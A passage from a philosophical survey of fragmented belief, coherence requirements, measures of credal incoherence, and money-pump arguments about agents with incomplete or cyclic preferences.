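Some cases fall between these two. Elga and Rayo borrow Eric Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. She still treats black people as less intelligent in her snap judgments, including those about job applicants. An access table can record this, with one row for argument and another for first impressions. But Juliet might know about her snap judgments and go on making them. Her division would then persist after she had noticed it, whereas Lewis's ended as soon as he noticed his.

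A severely divided mind might also count as more than one agent. Cherniak thinks that if a person's beliefs fell into a few large, sharply separated sets, each used in its own kind of situation, we might speak of a split personality. Two sets could share many beliefs and still belong to different persons, provided each was much more coherent than the two combined. Rovane's high-school student, who reasons from one set of values at home and another at school, would qualify only if she were far more divided than Lewis, whose fragments differed over little more than a street and a railway.

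### What counts as a compartment

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that compartments correspond to anything in the mind. Whether a memory comes to mind depends partly on how recently the person used it and what cues are present. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". These effects occur within a single memory system as well as between systems. Psychologists have evidence that one system handles knowledge of animals and another handles knowledge of tools. Yet a picture of an octopus can bring to mind a person's beliefs about octopuses but not her beliefs about spiders. If those beliefs conflicted, they would belong to separate compartments on the compartment view, even though the same system handles both.

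A defender could say that two beliefs are in different compartments just when they guide behaviour in different circumstances. Norby replies that this makes the theory trivial. On this definition, a person will act on a belief when its compartment is active, but "active" only means that she is acting on the beliefs in it.

Acting as if something is true in some circumstances is also not enough for believing it. Suppose a man complains that someone with a gold tooth stole his hat. His listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but for a few minutes she talks as if it were, to keep the conversation moving.

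Elga and Rayo reply that an access table is meant to describe a person's rational behaviour, not the mechanism of memory, just as a credence of 1/3 in rain is not meant to describe a number written in the brain. Its rows should be fine enough to capture as much of that behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically, so the theory makes predictions that could be false. For example, the witness's two rows cover every line-up and every sketch, so they predict that she will pick a bearded man from the next line-up too. Norby's charge would be fair against a theorist who added a new row each time she did something the table didn't predict.

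Elga and Rayo don't count every entry in a table as a belief. A person believes something only if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with believing it. The listener, for example, would not tell the police to look for a gold tooth. How much behaviour is enough remains vague, and Elga and Rayo accept that no simple rule connects tables with beliefs.

More recent work divides the mind in other ways. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, treats beliefs as answers to questions and links them by topic. On this view, a minimally rational person avoids blatant inconsistency but can miss conflicts between answers to different questions. Philosophers have also begun to apply the idea of fragmentation to ordinary opinion. Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied what people believe about vision and concluded that there is no single common-sense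 conception of it. This matters because philosophers of perception often claim that common sense supports their views.

Some failures of reasoning don't seem to involve compartments. Schwarz (2026) gives the example of a weak chess player who considers both the rules and the position of the pieces and still makes a bad move. She hasn't worked out that the rules and the position together entail that another move was better. Schwarz considers fragmentation more promising than a rival theory on which she gives some credence to an impossible situation where her move is safe, but he also calls fragmentation "a crude simplification". *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations of why people can't use all their information. One concerns how the information is divided among belief states, and the other concerns how people process their representations.

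### Whether fragmentation excuses irrationality

The model can seem to set too low a standard for rationality. If each choice need only be rational given the credences available at the time, it may be rational for Smith to hold his match to the petrol tank. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, defends the general approach but lists how to evaluate the rationality of fragmented believers as one of its unsolved problems.

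Rayo and Elga's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* offers a partial answer. As a person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious information become available to her, and choosing what to think about next is itself a decision with an expected utility. Rationality doesn't require her to see everything that follows from her beliefs, but it often requires her to think in ways that make them more unified. Smith, for example, could have asked himself whether the match was safe, which would have taken only a second and almost no effort.

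However, Smith has only his current credences to go on when he decides whether to stop and think. If none of them indicates danger, stopping will seem a waste of time. Cherniak notices the more general problem that nobody can investigate whether every investigation is worth making, because that would never end. At some point people have to rely on instinct and habit.

Cherniak would judge Smith's way of organising his memory as well as his act. Looking into the tank with a match was a mistake, but a system that occasionally produces such mistakes may still be the best available to someone with a limited memory. This defence has to be justified case by case, since Smith would have good reason to file matches under "fire" if he worked at a petrol station.

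## Whether coherence matters in itself and what partial coherence is worth

We can explain Smith's mistake by his failure to act on what he knew about petrol, without considering whether his beliefs fit together. Niko Kolodny argues in *Why be rational?* (2005) that people have reasons to believe and do particular things, but no further reason to make their attitudes coherent.

### Kolodny's challenge

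Suppose the man who told his visitor to come by the closed bridge had seen barriers across it that morning. The barriers are a reason to believe that it is closed and a reason not to believe that it is open. If he responds to them fully, no contradiction remains. Kolodny's argument generalises from cases like this:

1. People should believe what their evidence supports.
2. Evidence never supports both a claim and its denial.
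3. So anyone who follows the evidence will never believe both, and anyone who does believe both already has a belief that she should not have.

A separate duty to be consistent would therefore add nothing. It would also be a poor guide, because the man could satisfy it by persuading himself that he had imagined the barriers. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny calls the belief in such duties the "Myth of Formal Coherence".

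Kolodny also has to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. Suppose a woman believes that she has a rotten tooth and ought to see a dentist, but she hasn't made an appointment. She feels some pressure to make one. If we asked her why, she would mention the tooth and not the fit between her attitudes. Kolodny thinks the pressure comes from the reasons she believes she has, so she would feel it even if her tooth were healthy and she had no reason to go.

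The argument works only if reasons must be true. Heinzelmann notes in *Rationality is not coherence* that philosophers who explain rationality in terms of reasons count only facts as reasons, and typically add that the person must have access to them. Facts can't contradict one another, but if false beliefs could be reasons, a man who believed both that there were barriers and that there were none would have reason to think the bridge was closed and reason to think it was open.

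Reasons can still conflict, as when one honest neighbour reports that the bridge is closed and another that it is open. So the argument also depends on the assumption that each body of reasons, taken as a whole, supports only one attitude. In this case, that attitude is presumably suspending judgment. If the two reports made either belief acceptable, a man who heard both could believe in the morning that the bridge is closed and in the afternoon that it is open, contradicting himself without ever going against his evidence.

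Even when this assumption holds for each claim separately, a large set of beliefs can be inconsistent. In *Coherence*, Neta discusses a lottery in which exactly one ticket will win. With a thousand tickets, the evidence seems to support believing of each ticket that it will lose, but these beliefs can't all be true. Credences avoid this problem because a person can give each ticket a 999/1000 chance of losing, be certain that one will win, and obey every law of probability.

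The assumption is much more doubtful for preferences. Suppose the lawyer-clarinettist also has an offer to teach, and that for any two of the three jobs her reasons allow her to prefer either. She may then prefer law to the orchestra, the orchestra to teaching, and teaching to law. Each preference is allowed, but together they form a circle. Kolodny could answer that the circle is bad only if it harms her in some way, and that the harm is then an ordinary reason to avoid it. But he would have to show that there is such a harm, because her reasons for the separate preferences don't rule the circle out.

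### Requirements on combinations of attitudes

John Broome thinks rationality includes requirements of coherence. One of them, which he calls Enkrasia, is that if a person believes she ought to do something, and believes it is up to her whether she does it, then she intends to do it. Heinzelmann's example of a violation is a dieter who believes he ought to skip dessert, knows that nothing is forcing him to eat it, and intends to eat it anyway.

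Broome's requirement applies to the combination of belief and intention, so the dieter can satisfy it either by intending to skip dessert or by giving up his belief that he ought to. If intending were the only way to comply, people could create requirements for themselves just by believing in them, and a man who believed he ought to rob a bank would have to intend to rob it. Kolodny replies that some requirements can be satisfied in only one way. A dieter who has looked carefully at the medical evidence can't become more rational by letting his desire for cake change his conclusion.

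According to Daoust (2020), Broome is convinced that people ought to satisfy requirements of coherence but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this view.

Kolodny holds that someone deliberating should think only about her reasons and evidence. Alex Worsnip replies, as Daoust (2023) explains, that coherence matters to how she sets up her deliberation, because she should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits. A woman planning a holiday might compare a week in Lisbon with the same week in Oslo, but she doesn't have to weigh intending to spend the whole week in both as a third plan. This also deals with the three jobs, since her reasons may allow several rankings without allowing the circle. Kolodny can still ask why the circle is off-limits if it does her no harm.

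Worsnip has also proposed an account of what incoherence is. Attitudes are incoherent if anyone who saw clearly that she had them all would be disposed to give up at least one, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have them. Suppose a woman intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes that she must first intend to get ordained, but has no such intention. Once she sees this, we expect her to change something. If she felt no need to, we would suspect that she only wished she could officiate.

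Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, accept this as a test for incoherence but reject it as a definition. The woman reasons her way to a change in her attitudes, rather than simply finding that one of them fades, as the thought of snow might remind someone of Christmas. The natural explanation is that she has noticed that her attitudes are incoherent. If so, Worsnip's definition is circular, because it explains incoherence by a disposition that only incoherence can explain. In his later book, Worsnip claims only to offer a test, so the objection applies mainly to his earlier and more ambitious version.

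Fullhart and Martinez propose that a person's attitudes are coherent if they could all be satisfied without the person's state of mind changing. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention if the person carries it out. The woman's attitudes in the wedding case are incoherent because her belief can be true and her intention to officiate carried out only if she also intends to get ordained, which she does not.

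On this account, incoherence is bad because it guarantees that some belief is false or some intention fails. Rosa argues similarly in *Coherence and Knowability* that incoherence is bad because incoherent attitudes cannot all amount to knowledge. On both accounts, coherence matters for the sake of something else. Kolodny could accept much of this, since he thinks what matters about beliefs is whether they are true.

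Joint satisfiability may also be too strict a test of coherence. The lawyer-clarinettist wants both careers and knows she can't have both, so her desires fail the test. Fullhart and Martinez consider the objection that conflicting desires are not incoherent, and Marino's example of the woman with too little time for both work and family makes this objection serious.

Risberg and Fogal (2025) raise a different objection in *Coherence and Incoherence*. They reject the common assumption that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. For example, a belief that Lima is in Peru and an intention to buy stamps do not conflict, but they are unrelated. They argue that attitudes are coherent when some of them support others.

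### Requirements that conflict

Broome's requirements may also conflict with one another. Heinzelmann's main example is Agamemnon, who believes that, all things considered, he ought to sacrifice his daughter, and also that, all things considered, he ought not to. These beliefs do not contradict each other, because "I ought not to do it" means something different from "it is not true that I ought to do it". Since Agamemnon believes the choice is his, Enkrasia requires him to intend to sacrifice her and also to intend not to, but another of Broome's requirements forbids contradictory intentions.

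Broome answered that Agamemnon can satisfy all the requirements by giving up one of his beliefs. Heinzelmann objects that Agamemnon may be unable to give one up, or that his evidence may support both. Defenders of coherence would then also have to require that nobody believe she is in such a dilemma. Heinzelmann reports that Broome has accepted this in correspondence, though many philosophers think a person can rationally hold both beliefs.

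The further requirement is less harsh than it sounds. A judgment about what one ought to do, all things considered, is supposed to be final, so someone who reaches two opposite judgments has arguably not finished considering. A person can be torn without violating the requirement. The lawyer-clarinettist sees strong reasons for each job, but she has not concluded both that she ought to take the law job and that she ought to refuse it. She can sign either contract, as Levi would advise, without violating Enkrasia.

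Heinzelmann also argues that Enkrasia can conflict with Persistence of Intention, the requirement to keep an intention unless one reconsiders it or something cancels it. Suppose the dieter decides at lunch to skip dessert, and at dinner learns something that convinces him he ought to eat it. Enkrasia requires him to intend to eat it straight away. Broome does not list learning something new among the events that cancel an intention, so Persistence requires the dieter to keep his old one until he reconsiders. This case may show only that Broome's list of cancelling events is too short, but Heinzelmann concludes more broadly that we should understand rationality as responding to the reasons one has.

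### What an unreachable ideal is for

The laws of probability require people to be certain of every logical truth, however complicated, which no human can do. So if people are obliged to do only what they can, they are not obliged to be fully coherent.

Lyle Zynda compares coherence to the specification for a perfect cylinder. No lathe can produce one, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which of two parts is better, and it gives the factory a reason to buy a better lathe. Similarly, people who cannot be fully coherent may have reason to become more coherent as their abilities improve.

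David Christensen uses coherence to evaluate beliefs, not to tell people what to do. A paranoid man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him is irrational even if he cannot stop believing it. Christensen also thinks knowing one's own limits can be a reason to depart from the ideal. Suppose a woman proves a theorem and then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins most people's reasoning without their noticing. If the theorem is a logical truth, the laws of probability require her to be certain of it. But remaining certain would mean ignoring good evidence that her proof may be worthless.

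Zynda's comparison works only if more coherent credences are better at something, as a rounder cylinder fits its machine better. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that more coherent credences can better serve two functions of credences, guiding action and representing the world, as Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled* (2021). To show this, she first needs a way to measure how incoherent someone is.

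### Two measures of incoherence

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. These credences break the laws of probability because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If her credences set the prices she thinks fair, she will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 for both bets, gets back $1, and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bruno de Finetti defined coherent credences as those that do not expose a person to a Dutch book.

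A bookmaker could make the woman's loss as large as he liked by raising the stakes. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, therefore cap the stake on each bet at $1 and measure incoherence by the largest loss a bookmaker could guarantee, which here is $0.20.

The other way to measure her incoherence is by how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. She could lower both to 0.5, or lower one to 0.4 and leave the other alone. Either way the changes add up to 0.20, and no smaller total would make her coherent. De Bona and Staffel note that this distance always equals the guaranteed loss on one-dollar bets, as long as the credences are unconditional, meaning that none is a credence in one thing given another.

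Christensen's reading of the argument does not require the woman to bet, so it still applies if she never meets a bookmaker or turns one down. Her credences imply that the price of each bet is fair, yet anyone who bought both bets at those prices would be certain to lose, so she is mistaken about what the bets are worth.

Other ways of scaling the loss can change who counts as more incoherent. Suppose Ann has the credences just described and is coherent about everything else. Ben gives 0.56 to rain and 0.56 to no rain, and makes the same mistake about whether his train will be late. With each bet limited to $1, Ann's guaranteed loss is $0.20 and Ben's is $0.24, so Ben is more incoherent. If we instead divide the loss by the total stakes, Ann loses 10 per cent and Ben 6 per cent, so Ann is more incoherent. Staffel prefers the one-dollar limit, under which separate mistakes add up.

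Some philosophers doubt that coherence can be measured. Neta accepts that some sets of attitudes are more coherent than others but sees no reason to think we can place them all on one scale. Pethick (2025), in *Illusions of Degree*, goes further and denies that coherence comes in degrees. Distance from coherence is well defined for credences in a fixed list of claims, but the example of Ann and Ben shows that even there the ranking depends on which measure we choose.

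### Which moves towards coherence help

To find out whether becoming more coherent makes credences more accurate, we also need a measure of error. A common measure counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the gap between each credence and that value, and adds up the squares. If it rains, the woman's error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, her error is also 0.52. The table shows the credences she could move to.

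| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Guaranteed loss | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Lowering both credences to 0.5 reduces her error whether or not it rains, and going only halfway helps too. De Bona and Staffel (2017) prove in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that whenever a person moves her credences any distance along the straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, she becomes both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. Which credences are nearest depends on the measure of error. For squared error, they are the ones with the smallest sum of squared changes. That is why 0.5 and 0.5 count as nearest, although 0.6 and 0.4 are just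 as close if we add up the changes without squaring them.

The proof applies only to certain measures of error. One condition is that a coherent person must expect her own credences to have the lowest error. Unsquared gaps fail this condition. Someone who thinks rain 70 per cent likely would expect an error of 0.42 from a credence of 0.7 in rain, but only 0.30 from being certain of it, so she would expect to reduce her error by exaggerating. With squared gaps, the figures are 0.21 and 0.30, so she expects the least error from keeping the credence she has. The choice of measure also matters for the woman in the example, because with unsquared gaps, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 would leave her error unchanged at 1.

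Becoming coherent does not always improve accuracy. If the woman moves to credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses, but her error rises from 0.52 to 1.62 if it doesn't rain. Even moving to 0.6 and 0.4 makes her less accurate on a dry day. Among coherent credences, only those that put the chance of rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to be more accurate than her current ones. De Bona and Staffel describe reducing incoherence and improving accuracy as compatible but not equivalent aims.

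Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 arguably have some advantage, because no other credences are sure to be more accurate, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 are sure to beat 0.6 and 0.6 by 0.02. The woman could not be sure of gaining more than that 0.02 by any change. But unless she had evidence for rain, it would be unwise to move to 0.9 and 0.1, because she would risk an error of 1.62 to avoid a fault of 0.02.

The theorem thus gives people a reason to become more coherent, namely accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* presents this as a natural explanation of why coherence is a virtue, if the value of credences lies in their accuracy. The theorem is compatible with Kolodny's claim that coherence has no value of its own, but it shows that an incoherent person can improve her credences without new evidence and without knowing which of them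 is at fault.

### When a person knows more

A person with relevant evidence may do better by adopting coherent credences other than the nearest ones. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, would reduce his error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But he would do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. His error would then be 1.28 if the coin lands heads and 0.08 if it lands tails, so his expected error would be 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32.

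Konek also uses Joshua to argue that guaranteed betting loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. Suppose Joshua must choose between an option worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails and another worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. By the known chances, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. If he had moved to credences of 0.5 in each outcome, he would value the options at 3.5 and 2.5 and choose the first, which is worse, although nobody could make a Dutch book against him. With credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, he would correctly choose the second, even though a bookmaker could take just over half a cent from him on one-dollar bets.

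Konek would instead measure credences by how well the choices based on them turn out, averaged over the decisions a person might face. He proves that, for credences in a claim and its denial, some small move towards coherence is sure to improve both their accuracy and their guidance, provided that the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough. He does not fully defend that condition. Without it, a move that is sure to make credences more accurate may not be sure to make them better guides to choice.

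Incoherent people also have to respond to new evidence, and the rule that works for a coherent person may work badly for them. De Bona and Staffel describe Jane and Clara, who have the same credences: 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", and 0.9 in B. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.8. If a coherent person learned that B was true, her new credence in A would be her old credence in "A and B" divided by her old credence in B. That rule would give Jane and Clara 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for A and the same for not-A. These add up to less than 1, so Jane and Clara would still be incoherent. This fits the conclusion of *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel 2017) that imperfect people do not always get the best results by following ideal rules.

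De Bona and Staffel suggest that people should plan to respond to evidence in whatever way adds least to their guaranteed loss. Jane plans to assign credence 0.5 to A and 0.5 to not-A if she learns B, while Clara plans to assign 0.3 and 0.7. Both would end up coherent, but the coherent credences nearest to their starting credences would put A between 0.44 and 0.56 once B is known. Jane's plan falls within that range and adds nothing to her loss, whereas Clara's falls outside it.

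*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic 2021) raises a difficulty for ranking imperfect people by their coherence. If they follow the ordinary rule for learning, how coherent they end up can depend on what they happen to learn. Suppose Jane also gives 0.05 to "A and not-B", 0.05 to "not-A and not-B", and 0.1 to not-B. If she learns not-B, she ends up with 0.5 for A and 0.5 for not-A, which is coherent. If she learns B, she ends up with 0.44 for each, and her incoherence rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, even though she has reasoned equally well in both cases. De Bona and Staffel can reply that she should not use the ordinary rule, since their own rule would make her coherent whichever she learned.

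## Whether unresolved preferences lead to avoidable losses

A trader can take money from someone with cyclic preferences, much as a bookmaker can from someone with incoherent credences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1950s example in which a dean has three contracts for a job candidate.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
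| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers contract A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. He pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

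A candidate who knew the dean's plan could avoid the loss. He would foresee that if he took B, he would end up paying to get A back. He prefers C to that outcome, so he would take C and stop. In Gustafsson's version he pays anyway, because the dean asks for the money first. The dean offers to confirm contract A at once for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that, C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C over A. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between B and A less $20, and he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

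Every move this reasoning recommends ends the meeting. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents this as an advantage, because the argument then needs no assumption about how the candidate would behave after making an irrational choice.

### Two ways to lose through a gap

The dean succeeds because the candidate prefers what each trade would give him. The lawyer-clarinettist has a preference gap, so she has no preference for switching from one job to the other. Van Hees and colleagues argue that rational choice can still be possible in cases like hers. But she might lose something over several choices, even if each one is acceptable.

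Let A be the original law job, A+ the same job with $1,000 more, and B the orchestra. She prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each law job.

In one case she holds A+, trades it for B, and then trades B for A. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they leave her $1,000 worse off. In the other case she holds A and could trade it for B, then B for A+. She turns down B because she doesn't prefer it to A, so she never gets A+.

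She doesn't have to suffer either loss. In the first case she could just as well keep B, and then she would only have swapped one job for another. Still, she would like to be sure of avoiding both losses.

The veto committee from *Why Subagents?* trades only when every member agrees, so it avoids the first loss. It keeps A+ because its musical member would gain from B but its security-minded member would not. In the second case, the same veto keeps the committee at A, so it misses the extra $1,000 that both members would have accepted.

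### A contract between the parts

Wentworth later decided that this second loss was a serious problem for his veto committee. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the committee's members would agree to give up some of their vetoes. Their example is John and David, who share pizzas and value the toppings as follows.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
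| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy unless both give up their vetoes.

Whether John and David both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on how often each swap is available. Suppose that over 70 evenings they start with mushroom 20 times and can swap it for anchovy, and start with anchovy 50 times and can swap it for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain his favourite, anchovy, 20 times and lose it 50 times. In Wentworth and Lorell's solution, John gives up his veto, and a lottery held when they sign the contract gives David a 0.4 chance of giving up his.

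| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 50 | 0 | 170 | 90 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 50 | 160 | 170 |
| The lottery (on average) | 0 | 50 | 20 | 190 | 110 |

The lottery leaves the average number of anchovy pizzas at 50 and turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, so both men expect to gain.

The contract also changes what the pair prefer as a group. If David loses his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but they rank both above mushroom, so a utility function can represent their preferences by giving pepperoni and anchovy equal value. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can gain from such a contract whenever the group has no preference between two options and still has none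 after one of them is slightly improved. Only a utility maximiser has preferences that no further contract would improve.

They acknowledge several weak points. John and David ignore the future when they consider each swap but plan for it carefully when they sign the contract. That is odd in a single agent, though it makes sense if a designer or evolution shapes the agent's preferences in advance. The two men also need similar expectations about which swaps will come up, or there may be no lottery that both find attractive. Finally, the men have to reach a bargain and keep it, which Ngo thinks real parties often can't trust one another to do.

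### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley blames the second loss on the veto rule rather than the gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he criticises the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility will pursue a strategy worse than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Another theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

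Thornley proposes that agents with gaps follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If the woman has given up A+ for B, she refuses A. In the second case, she must also look ahead. She knows that taking B would let her get A+, so keeping A would mean turning down A+ for something worse. She therefore takes B, and can then keep it or switch to A+.

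| Rule | Holds A+, can trade for B, then A | Holds A, can trade for B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything not worse than the present job | May end with A | May end with A |
| Trade only for something better | Keeps A+ | Keeps A |
| Avoid anything worse than an option turned down | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with B or A+ |

Her gaps remain. If A and B are the only jobs available, she may take either.

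This policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she gives up job A for a choice between jobs B and C, and the policy rules out B because it is worse than A. Taking C would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A.

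### Gustafsson's argument against gaps

Gustafsson denies that a rational person has to remember in this way, because he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. When the woman chooses between B and A, the better law job is no longer available. On his view, refusing A because of that job would be like sitting through a bad film because one has paid for the ticket. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as critical to the arguments.

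If Gustafsson is right, she does nothing irrational in taking A over B. Yet the two trades leave her with A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers. He holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the preferences behind it are irrational. So if her preferences are rational, her mistake must be giving up A+ for B. He also holds that a choice can't become rational because of what the person does later, so giving up A+ was a mistake even if she goes on to keep B. As a precaution, she should therefore not give up an option for a course that might leave her with something worse and could not leave her with anything she prefers.

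Precaution protects her from the first loss but exposes her to another scheme. Suppose she holds the law job and knows that four offers are coming. If she accepts any of them, the offers stop.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What precaution implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law less $100 | Offer 2 | Accept, since refusing might lead to law less $200 |
| 2 | Law less $200 | Offer 3 | She may accept or refuse |
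| 3 | The orchestra | Offer 4 | Accept, since refusing might lead to the orchestra less $100 |
| 4 | The orchestra less $100 | She keeps the law job | She may accept or refuse |

She would accept the third offer if she reached it, so refusing the second would lead to the orchestra. She might accept or refuse the second. If she refused the first offer, she could therefore end up with either law less $200 or the orchestra, and she prefers neither to law less $100. So she accepts the first offer and pays $100 as a precaution, although she could have kept her full salary by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences have no gaps.

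The argument's weak point is that she pays only to protect herself from her own later choice. If she can rely on herself to refuse law less $200, she has no reason to spend $100 on protection. Gustafsson answers that even certainty about her later choice would not help, because it would not be irrational for her to choose differently when the time came. But she only needs to know that she will refuse, even if accepting would not be irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) likewise holds that nobody can exploit a resolute person, who sticks to her plan, though it argues that rationality does not require her to be resolute.

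This dispute affects the case for transitivity and independence as well as completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to someone who may rationally have gaps in their preferences.

Gustafsson has a good answer to the complaint that nobody could rank everything. A person needs only a method for ranking options when they come up, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing the sum of every pair. This answers Kim's point that there are too many possibilities to grasp, but it doesn't help the lawyer-clarinettist, who has compared the two jobs carefully and found that she has no method for ranking them.

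### Losses without a mistake

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* agrees with Gustafsson that past options don't matter, but it concludes from a comparison of two situations that people can bring avoidable losses on themselves without being any less rational.

In one situation, the woman has turned down A+ for the orchestra, and she can now keep the orchestra job or switch to A, the law job. She has to keep the orchestra job to avoid a loss. In the other, she has turned down a slightly better orchestra job for A, and she has to keep A rather than switch to the ordinary orchestra job to avoid a loss. She is choosing between the same two jobs each time, so if only the jobs in front of her matter, the orchestra can't be the more rational choice in one situation and the law in the other.

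*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* objects to the reply that each of her choices is rational but the series is not. It argues that she would then have two conflicting assessments of what to do at the second choice. If the assessment of the series never prevails, it gives her no guidance, and if it does prevail, past options matter after all. The paper compares her to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still reach an outcome that is worse for both.

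The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner who cooperates gives up the gain from cheating, while the woman doesn't prefer A to the orchestra and so gives up nothing by keeping it. The paper accepts that she may use the job she turned down as a tie-breaker, and denies only that she must. She can therefore rationally avoid the loss, even if suffering it would not be irrational.

### Paying to avoid information

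Another recent money pump concerns beliefs. Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, as in the Ellsberg problem. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under very general conditions such people will pay for something they could have kept for free.

Suppose a woman would rather bet that a fair coin landed heads than that there is life on other planets. She would also rather bet that it landed tails than that there is no such life. Someone then offers to tell her whether the two facts match, meaning either that the coin landed heads and there is life or that it landed tails and there is none.

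If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on life does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on no life does. Both of her preferences then disappear. If they don't match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on no life does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on life does. Preferring the bet on heads to the bet on life would then amount to preferring the bet on no life to the bet on tails, which is the reverse of her other preference. So she knows in advance that at least one of her preferences will disappear or reverse.

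Suppose it is her preference for heads over life. She holds a ticket on heads that carries a small charge. Once she has the information, she will swap it for a ticket on life that carries no charge. For now, she prefers the heads ticket, even with a slightly larger charge. She therefore pays the larger charge to stop trading before she gets the information, although she could have kept her ticket at the original charge by refusing every offer.

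This argument assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to someone like Levi's agent, whose set of credences leaves gaps in her preferences. Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's separate argument for those cases. They also grant that inferring irrationality from exploitability faces many objections that need answers. A resolute person could escape this money pump by deciding to keep her ticket, but once she had the information, she would have to act against her preference. The lawyer-clarinettist can stick to her plan without ever acting against a preference.

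### Choosing among whole plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns the defence of gaps into a general rule, with proofs. At each stage, the agent considers the plans still open to her that she finds acceptable, and follows any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage.

Petersen adapts a rule for deciding which plans are acceptable from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then every option that she considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose the woman is indifferent between A and a job at a bank, but has a preferential gap between the bank job and A+. She eliminates A because A+ is better, and then the bank job because she considers it exactly as good as A. The rule allows intransitive preferences, as long as no cycle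 of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

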